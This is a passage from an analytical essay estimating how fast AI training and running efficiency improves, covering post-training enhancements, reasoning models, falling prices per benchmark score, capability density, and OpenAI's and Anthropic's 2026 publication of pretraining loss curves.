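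The estimates come from a search of published results for small enhanced models that beat larger plain ones, not from new experiments. These comparisons usually give a lower bound on the gain.

One example is Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Pretraining took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP and fine-tuning about 10¹⁹. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Toolformer gained nothing in translation, although it could use a translation tool.

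Another is chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On school mathematics problems, this raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Both versions trained on the same number of tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. The prompting was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of at least 540 ÷ 62, or about 9.

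| Enhancement | Equivalent increase in training compute | Added training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | over 20x on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | about 9x on school mathematics | none | up to 10x |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26x on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
| Training that second model on each step of a solution | about 8x on mathematics | 0.001% | unchanged |
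| Imitating a stronger model's explanations | about 10x on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Human demonstrations and ratings (InstructGPT) | over 3,900x on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey gave more than 5x. Ho's newsletter later gave the usual range as 5x to 30x, but a few results are far higher. The InstructGPT figure is based on human raters' preferences, which the model was trained to optimize.

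Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure. Researchers may choose tests on which their method does well, and a huge gain on a test can simply mean that extra pretraining barely helps on that test. For one combination of cleaner data and majority voting, a straight-line extrapolation gave an implausible 1.2 million-fold gain in competition mathematics.

The gains also don't multiply. Six techniques used together in AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, gave a gain of only about 6x. And since each figure in the survey describes a single technique on particular tests, the survey can't be used to estimate a yearly rate of improvement.

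### Reasoning models

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same idea to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model it was probably built on. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute.

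The gain was about 9x on the science test GPQA Diamond and around 10x on two tests of high-school competition mathematics, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones. Counting a full 20% would lower the 9x gain to 7.5x.

A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave about 10x, but with a range from 1x to 100x. The estimate assumes that the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

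The true gain may be larger. Some of the improvement along the curve may come from better pretraining methods rather than more compute, as with the Rosetta Stone slope estimated from all models. If so, the curve underestimates the compute needed to reach o1's score.

The gain was much smaller on some tasks. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and text editing. Reasoning models also did little better than ordinary ones on a creative-writing benchmark and on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Scores improved by more than 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, but essentially not at all on about 10% of them.

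A likely reason is that a program can check mathematical answers, which gives training a clear signal. But benchmark questions also tend to have checkable answers, so the 10% figure probably understates how often reasoning training fails to help in ordinary use.

Later trends fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

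### Longer answers are not a training gain

Part of the tenfold gain comes from computation when the model is used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could compare the two modes. They attribute the gain about equally to reasoning training and to longer thinking. That is a factor of about 3.2 each, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10.

Part of the 3.2x attributed to training comes from longer output, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Turning extended thinking on multiplies the output by another 10 to 20.

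AlphaCode is a clearer case of shifting some compute from training to use, rather than finding a way to train an equally able model with less compute. A version with about 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train. But the smaller one generated 1,000 times as many programs, each with about a thirtieth of the compute, so it used roughly 30 times as much compute per problem.

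A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users, but the cost of answering recurs with every use, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes. Suppose, as an invented example, that reasoning lets a 100-billion-parameter model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP match one of the same size trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If each answer takes 10,000 extra tokens, at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the extra computation cancels the saving in training computation after 45 billion answers.

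Models can also become more efficient at answering questions, which requires a separate measure. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) divides a model's average accuracy by the logarithm of the compute it uses per question. This ratio, which doesn't account for training compute, has risen over time, and the gap between models widened in 2025 as specialized reasoning models appeared.

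### How reinforcement-learning methods change the curve

Better reinforcement-learning methods can change the shape of a training curve, so a single compute-efficiency gain may not describe them. Khatri and colleagues tested this in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours in all. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tracked the share it solved on 1,000 held-out problems. In simplified notation, they fitted:

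R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The longest run used 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half.

Some changes mainly affect the curve's steepness, B. For example, changing the loss function raised B from 1.77 to 2.01. Reaching 90% of the total gain takes M × 9^(1/B) of compute, which is 3.5 times M with the original loss function and 3.0 times M with the new one. If M stays the same, the new loss function therefore reduces the compute needed to reach that point by a factor of about 1.16, and by more as the model nears its ceiling.

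Other changes raise the ceiling. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, well beyond the error margin of 0.02. The gain from a higher ceiling depends heavily on the target. The table uses the two measured ceilings but assumes that both recipes start at 0.30, with the same M and a B of 2:

| Target success rate | Compute with a ceiling of 0.52 (multiples of M) | Compute with a ceiling of 0.61 (multiples of M) | Compute-efficiency gain |
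|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.3x |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.3x |
| 0.515 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 4.4x |
| 0.55 | out of reach | 2.0 | no finite value |

Erdil and Besiroglu had the same problem with ImageNet, where setting a target just above the best accuracy yet achieved gave an absurd yearly rate of improvement.

Small experiments can also favour the wrong method. Training with smaller batches, or with answers limited to 14,000 tokens instead of 32,000, gave better results early and worse results later. The benefit of a change depends on the rest of the recipe. In the team's final recipe, removing the 32-bit arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still hurt a larger one.

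The study measures compute in chip-hours, so some of its gains come from better use of the chips. One of the largest efficiency gains came from a system that reduced the time chips spent idle. The study compares recipes from roughly the same period, so it gives no yearly rate.

The practical importance of the ceilings is less clear. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, so most runs with limited compute don't reach it. A formula with no ceiling, in which performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, also fitted its data very well. The formula's predictions were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated only two to three times beyond their data, so neither study shows what happens with much more compute.

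### Why GPT-5 could use less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of post-training compute, tripling post-training takes 2 extra units, while tripling pretraining takes 200.

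Part of the resulting gain can happen only once, like the gain from Chinchilla proportions. As post-training grows, tripling it takes more compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and tripling either stage would then take the same amount of compute. Extrapolating the savings from the first reasoning models would therefore overstate later progress, unless the methods keep improving.

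Compute in one stage can also replace compute in the other. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Counting only that stage would make the larger model look more efficient, but its size also meant that pretraining took more compute.

The GPT-5 comparison doesn't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping. Epoch AI thinks that post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 to the same degree would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage under pressure from competitors. Development didn't necessarily get cheaper, either. OpenAI's estimated spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

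### Anthropic's 3x a year

The yearly figure for post-training comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which sets out when the company will strengthen its safeguards. The footnote estimates how fast the effective compute of leading models grew between 2018 and 2024:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35x a year

The 4.2x factor is growth in training compute, and the 2.8x factor is Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. Both have published sources. The 3x factor is for post-training enhancements, and Anthropic labels it only an "informal estimate". Without that factor, the total would be about 12x.

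Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic says it has no metric for these improvements, so it schedules new safety tests by calendar time, after six months' worth of them. The 3x is therefore best read as a placeholder, and its match with the 3x for pretraining is not evidence that the two stages improve at the same rate. Ho's newsletter likewise says that Anthropic doesn't seem to have meant the number to be taken seriously.

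*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the estimate is informal but still multiplies it by growth in effective compute from pretraining. The paper concludes that the best models improve as if training compute were growing more than 30x a year.

Anthropic repeated the calculation unchanged in May 2025. By July 2026 it had dropped the 35x from its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers instead to a doubling of the rate of progress. Its illustration uses 3x growth in compute and a 3x improvement in algorithms, with no separate factor for post-training.

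Ho's February 2026 survey lists only three estimates for post-training: one from the 2023 survey of enhancements, Anthropic's 3x estimate, and the tenfold gain from early reasoning models. Epoch AI had added no newer estimate to the list of its work on software progress by late November. Ho considers the rate of progress in post-training one of the field's big open problems.

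## What falling prices show

AI companies rarely publish the compute behind their models, but those that sell access must post prices. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13x a year since 2023. The best-known attempt to exclude the effects of cheaper chips and narrower profit margins estimates that algorithms account for around 3x a year. That estimate covers the cost of running models, which can fall even while the cost of training them rises.

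### What goes into a price

The price of an answer is a product of four things:

price = tokens used × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

A more efficient model needs fewer tokens or fewer operations per token. The cost per operation falls when chips get cheaper or when better software uses more of their capacity. The markup, which is the ratio of price to cost, shrinks when competitors arrive and can drop below 1. Nils Lehr, a reader of Epoch AI's price study, objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be due to subsidy. A subsidy would exaggerate the trend only if it were growing.

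Prices per million tokens don't account for how many tokens a model uses to answer a question. If a new model charges half as much per token but writes ten times as many, each answer costs five times as much. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI used prices per token and found that they fell by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by 40x a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

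### A fall of 13x a year

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score over time on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a 13x decline over a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize the study and give an example from the science test GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3, which they date to January 2025, could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. They give the fall as 725-fold. (The rounded prices give 750.)

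A 725-fold drop over 18 months is about 81x a year, far above the average of 13x, partly because prices fall fastest when a score is new. The cost of reaching a new score falls 66% a quarter, or 75x a year, but two years later it falls only 32% a quarter, or 4.7x a year. If the rate slowed evenly between those values, a typical score would become about 140 times cheaper in its first 18 months, so the drop in the o3 example was faster than is typical even for a new score.

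Cheaper chips explain very little of the 725-fold fall in price. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49x a year, 18 months of hardware progress gives a factor of 1.8. The remaining factor of about 400 must come from some mix of fewer tokens, fewer operations per token, better use of the chips and a lower markup, but two prices are not enough to separate these causes. The prices also give no information about training, so OpenAI may have used either more or less compute to train Luna than o3.

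Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, the starting price overstates the cost of producing an answer. But the early drop in price could also be partly technical, because the first model to reach a score may be much larger than it needs to be, as Grok 3 apparently was in Scher's data on training compute.

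The rate of price decline also varies by subject, from 7–10x a year on the game-based puzzles to 16–19x a year in mathematics. Dividing the overall 13x by the chip trend leaves nearly 9x a year, which still includes any change in profit margins.

### Dividing out chips and margins

*The Price of Progress* tries to remove both. The MIT FutureTech team multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, taking the cheapest provider each time. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted:

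ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here price is the cost of running the whole benchmark and t is time in years. The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores can barely move. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a fixed score. A value of −1.53, for example, means the price falls by a factor of e^1.53, or 4.6, each year.

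The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. To limit the effect of profit margins, the team repeated the fit on open-weight models alone. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computation.

For chips, the paper assumes that the cost of the same hardware performance falls 30% a year, and so multiplies each rate by 0.70:

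GPQA Diamond: 4.602 × 0.70 = 3.22

Mock AIME: 4.680 × 0.70 = 3.28

| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, chips removed | 90% interval for the last rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x | 4.6x | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7x | 4.7x | 3.3x | 1.4x to 7.9x |

The hardware adjustment contains a small error. The title of the team's source gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 gives estimates of 3.5x and 3.6x. Using Epoch AI's newer trend of 1.49x would give 3.1x for both. These differences are small compared with the width of the intervals.

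The adjustment for margins is more doubtful. The team estimates the effect of competition by dividing the rate for closed models by the rate for open ones. Replacing the closed-model rate with the table's rate for all models gives an effect of about 1.2x a year in science and 2.5x in mathematics. But a company charges the same price per token for both subjects, so a shrinking markup should affect both about equally. Some of the difference between the rates in mathematics may therefore be chance, or real technical progress by closed developers that the restriction to open models excludes.

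The choice of models matters even more. With every open model included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year, less than the assumed fall in hardware costs. Taken literally, this would mean that algorithms got worse. The team suggests that many developers optimize for other things, such as speed or abilities that these benchmarks don't test. That is plausible, but the main sample leaves out later models that brought no improvement, which favours finding a steep decline.

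As in the o3 example, prices fell faster for higher scores. Among all models, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest.

The team supports its estimate of 3x a year with an experimental study of energy efficiency, which reported a 3.1x gain from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. But that is only about 1.8x a year. The remaining 3x also includes more than algorithmic progress, which the team defines as a reduction in the operations a task requires. A host that uses more of its chips' capacity can lower its prices without reducing the number of operations.

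A broader price index falls more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to adjust for quality. The adjusted price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or 2.1x. When each model's own price was tracked without that adjustment, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by only 0.10 log points a year, or 1.1x. Some benchmarks showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have trained on the questions. Leaving those benchmarks out hardly changed the ranking of models but changed the adjusted index's annual fall by 0.49 log points.

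The price per completed task had stopped falling over the period Zhu could measure, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price per token fell. This is compatible with Roodman's 13x, since Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market.

All these rates describe catch-up progress. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3x to 18x a year. It also found that GPQA Diamond scores in its main sample improved only about half as fast once it held the cost of a run constant.

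### The densing law

Prices can be avoided altogether by counting parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would need to get the same benchmark scores. Density is this count divided by the model's actual number of parameters. If a model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3.

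To find the effective size, the researchers trained small reference models and fitted a scaling law for the loss on the benchmarks' answers. The small models mostly guessed at random, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to relate that loss to scores. Working backwards through the two curves, they could convert any model's score into an effective size.

They applied this to 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density to date doubled about every 3.3 months, or 12x a year. For example, four months after Mistral-7B came out, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched it with about a third of the parameters. The later journal version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or 11x a year, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University.

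Higher density lowers the cost of running a model at a given level of performance, because generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so halving the parameters roughly halves the computation. Prices have fallen faster than density has risen. Xiao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, with the stronger Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cost $0.075 in August 2024. The price fell 267-fold in 20 months, while density doubling every 3.3 months would explain only about a 67-fold drop. They credit much of the difference to better software for serving models.

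The law is a limited measure even of running costs. It covers only base models, before post-training, and doesn't account for how many tokens a model writes. As reasoning becomes more common, Xiao and colleagues suggest counting the operations per answer instead. They also warn that some developers include test-like material in pretraining, which inflates density.

Density has not risen for every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 points a year. The measured trend was about 1.6 points a year, indistinguishable from zero. Density did rise on reasoning benchmarks, so a small new model can reason as well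 as a large old one without knowing as many facts. A price trend based on reasoning tests probably overstates how fast factual knowledge is getting cheaper.

### Cheaper to run, more expensive to train

Density does not adjust for the amount of text a model was trained on. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which takes 11 times as much compute for a model of the same size.

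Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law shows how the trade works. With their fitted constants (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), these three models would all reach the same loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2.5 billion | 0.9 trillion | 1.4 × 10²² | 5 × 10⁹ |
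| 1.25 billion | 4.9 trillion | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10⁹ |

The smallest model costs an eighth as much to run as the largest but takes three times as much compute to train. If benchmark scores follow the loss, its density is eight times as high, although all three models use the same methods and the same kind of data. An analyst who read this as an eightfold algorithmic gain in training would be wrong, because the smallest model is less efficient to train.

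The smallest model needs an extra 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in training but saves 1.75 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token it processes in use, so it takes less compute overall after about 1.4 trillion tokens. The more customers a developer expects, the more it makes sense to train a small model for longer than a scaling law recommends. Growth in the use of AI can therefore raise density and lower prices without any new invention.

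Reasoning models shift the balance the other way, since they save training compute but write longer answers.

Researchers disagree about whether the 3x from prices supports the similar figure for pretraining. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two as agreeing, and gives the price-based 3.22x half the weight in a pool of four estimates of efficiency. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the two figures measure different things and match by coincidence. Byrnes accepts the 3x for running models but attributes it mainly to distillation. Small models trained on the outputs of the largest models improve as those models do, and so reach scores that once required a large model.

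Byrnes is right that the two rates measure different things, and the price-based interval of 1.5x to 6.8x is wide enough to include almost any estimate for pretraining. It is less certain that distillation is the main cause. When Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger ones they came from, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its original. They suspect that the others had too little training after compression. But a distilled model can still outperform older models of its own size, which would be enough to lower the price of a given score.

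## What AI companies have said and published

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving by about 4x a year, but published no data to support this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released the losses of their own models. Neither has said how much compute went into each model, so nobody outside the companies can use the losses to calculate a yearly rate of improvement.

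In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei started from the 1.68x a year that OpenAI's 2020 study had found for image classifiers. He thought progress had probably sped up a good deal since then, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him as putting the current rate at "maybe ~4x/year".

Amodei noted that the 2020 figure left out hardware and how efficiently software uses it, but he did not say whether the 4x leaves them out too. If the 4x includes cheaper chips, at Epoch AI's rate of 1.49x a year, algorithms account for only 2.7x (4 ÷ 1.49).

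Amodei's guess also supported his argument that the low training cost of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was roughly what the ordinary trend would produce. A faster trend makes that easier to believe. The figure deserves some weight because the head of an AI company sees results that outsiders don't. But like Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x for post-training, it has no published derivation.

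### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's base models, before post-training. OpenAI measures this on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which began to solve open problems in mathematics, scored about 0.76. The corresponding perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

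Two days later, METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plotted OpenAI's 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

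Loss fell less evenly than the straight lines suggest. At 0.022 a year, it would have fallen by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and early 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The only large improvement in between was GPT-4.5, a bigger model. The first line therefore averages one early drop and a long plateau into a steady decline. The second line covers less than a year of releases.

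OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems automating its work, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This explanation groups research with compute, but an efficiency estimate has to separate them. If most of the drop came from larger training runs, it would show little algorithmic progress.

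gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, nicknamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI could then train several larger models in quick succession, using chips that had become available during the delay. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, which would fit the five or six months that gw puts between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

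gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the explanation to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It fits both OpenAI's account and the timing of the break. If it is right, neither line gives the normal pace, because the plateau leaves out research that OpenAI had already done and the steep part counts it all at once. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or just under 0.06 a year. That average is a better guide to OpenAI's long-run progress in pretraining, but it still mixes compute with algorithms.

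### Why loss alone gives no efficiency rate

An invented example shows how much depends on the missing compute. Suppose that a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and reached a loss of 0.90. Its 2026 model has a loss of 0.80, which the 2025 recipe could have reached with 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute-efficiency gain over the year depends on what the 2026 model actually used:

| Training compute of the 2026 model (FLOP) | Compute-efficiency gain |
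|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 1x |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3x |
| 10²⁵ | 10x |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 50x |

The published loss curve would look the same in all four cases.

A plateau in loss is just as ambiguous, because pretraining can become more efficient without the loss improving. Mowshowitz concludes from the similar scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. That is a fair reading of how strong the base models were, but if GPT-5.2's base model took a tenth of GPT-4's compute, pretraining became ten times as efficient. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, as they would if OpenAI had learned to match its largest model with a much smaller one.

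Even an analyst who knew the compute used for every model would need to know how much compute the old recipe needs to reach the new recipe's loss. In the example this was 10²⁶ FLOP, but finding it for a real model requires training models of several sizes with the old recipe and measuring their loss on the same text. OpenAI has not published an old recipe's curve of loss against compute for its internal code.

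The compute needed for a given drop in loss also depends on the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach on this code. OpenAI does not know the floor, and expects small improvements to mean more as models get close to it. For example, if the part of the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.1, and the floor is zero, going from 0.90 to 0.80 takes (0.90 ÷ 0.80)^10, or 3.2 times the compute. If the floor is 0.5, it takes (0.40 ÷ 0.30)^10, or 18 times. The sevenfold acceleration in METR's analysis measures how fast loss fell, so it does not imply a sevenfold acceleration in efficiency.

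### Tokenizers and the test code

Loss is an average per token, so it also depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the text. For example, two models might predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one model's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 225, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. If they don't, and the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, the curve understates the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the switch can't explain a sudden fall in 2026.

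Bits per byte avoids the problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = total loss ÷ (bytes × ln 2)

Both tokenizers in the example give 0.32 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested that companies may need to use bits per byte to compare their models. Microsoft could make one comparison without it, because its MAI-2 model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test code. MAI-2's base model scored 0.819, which Suleyman places close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. As with OpenAI's own models, the score measures how good the model is, not how efficiently it was trained.

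OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is. A small sample is less of a problem here than in a single measurement, because every model predicts the same code, so an unusually hard file raises all the losses.

A more serious limitation is that the test text is code. OpenAI says that GPT-2's and GPT-3's ability to predict code is a poor proxy for their general capabilities, given what they were trained on. The same could apply, to a lesser degree, to later models. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, or code that was more like its own, loss on this test would have fallen faster than loss on other text. Publishing the same curve for ordinary prose would help show whether this happened.

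### Anthropic's losses and its compute ceiling

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own pretraining losses. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and also worked on the early scaling law. The loss curve runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last of the three has a much lower loss than the models before it.

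The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Kaplan used the figures to argue against a proposal in OpenAI's essay that companies should agree on limits based partly on loss. The objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and another Chinese outlet gives the numbers in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

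| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, which is consistent with OpenAI having built all three on the same base model or close variants of it, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher, while o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. On this index, reasoning training therefore raised the score more than the improvement in pretraining from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 did. The comparison can't be converted into a compute-efficiency gain without compute figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

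According to IT之家, Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. 机器之心 quotes him as saying that Anthropic's statement applies to single training runs and covers some of the models that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that it includes post-training, which most published compute figures leave out.

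A ceiling on a new model's compute can set a minimum for the efficiency gain. Suppose Anthropic had trained an older Claude model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A newer model under the ceiling would have used at most twice as much, so any fall in loss beyond what doubling compute would produce would have to come from better algorithms. But Anthropic has given no compute figures for its older models, and it didn't specify in its statement which new models are under the ceiling, so the two disclosures together don't give a rate of improvement.

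Company disclosures are immediately useful for correcting other people's estimates. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He now thinks versions 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10²⁶. Using the old guess to compare Opus with an earlier model would have made Opus look less than a third as efficient as it was. The errors in the first version of Scher's catch-up analysis had the opposite effect.

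The most capable models may exceed the ceiling. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with larger amounts of compute for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. The count for a single run would also leave out the compute used to train any teacher model. For example, Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling a larger Mythos model. If so, Opus 4.8 could be well under 10²⁶ FLOP only because Anthropic had already used more than that to train the Mythos model.

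Nesov also suspects that both companies keep training existing base models on more text instead of starting from scratch. If so, some of the lower points on the loss curves come from giving an older model more compute, not from new methods.

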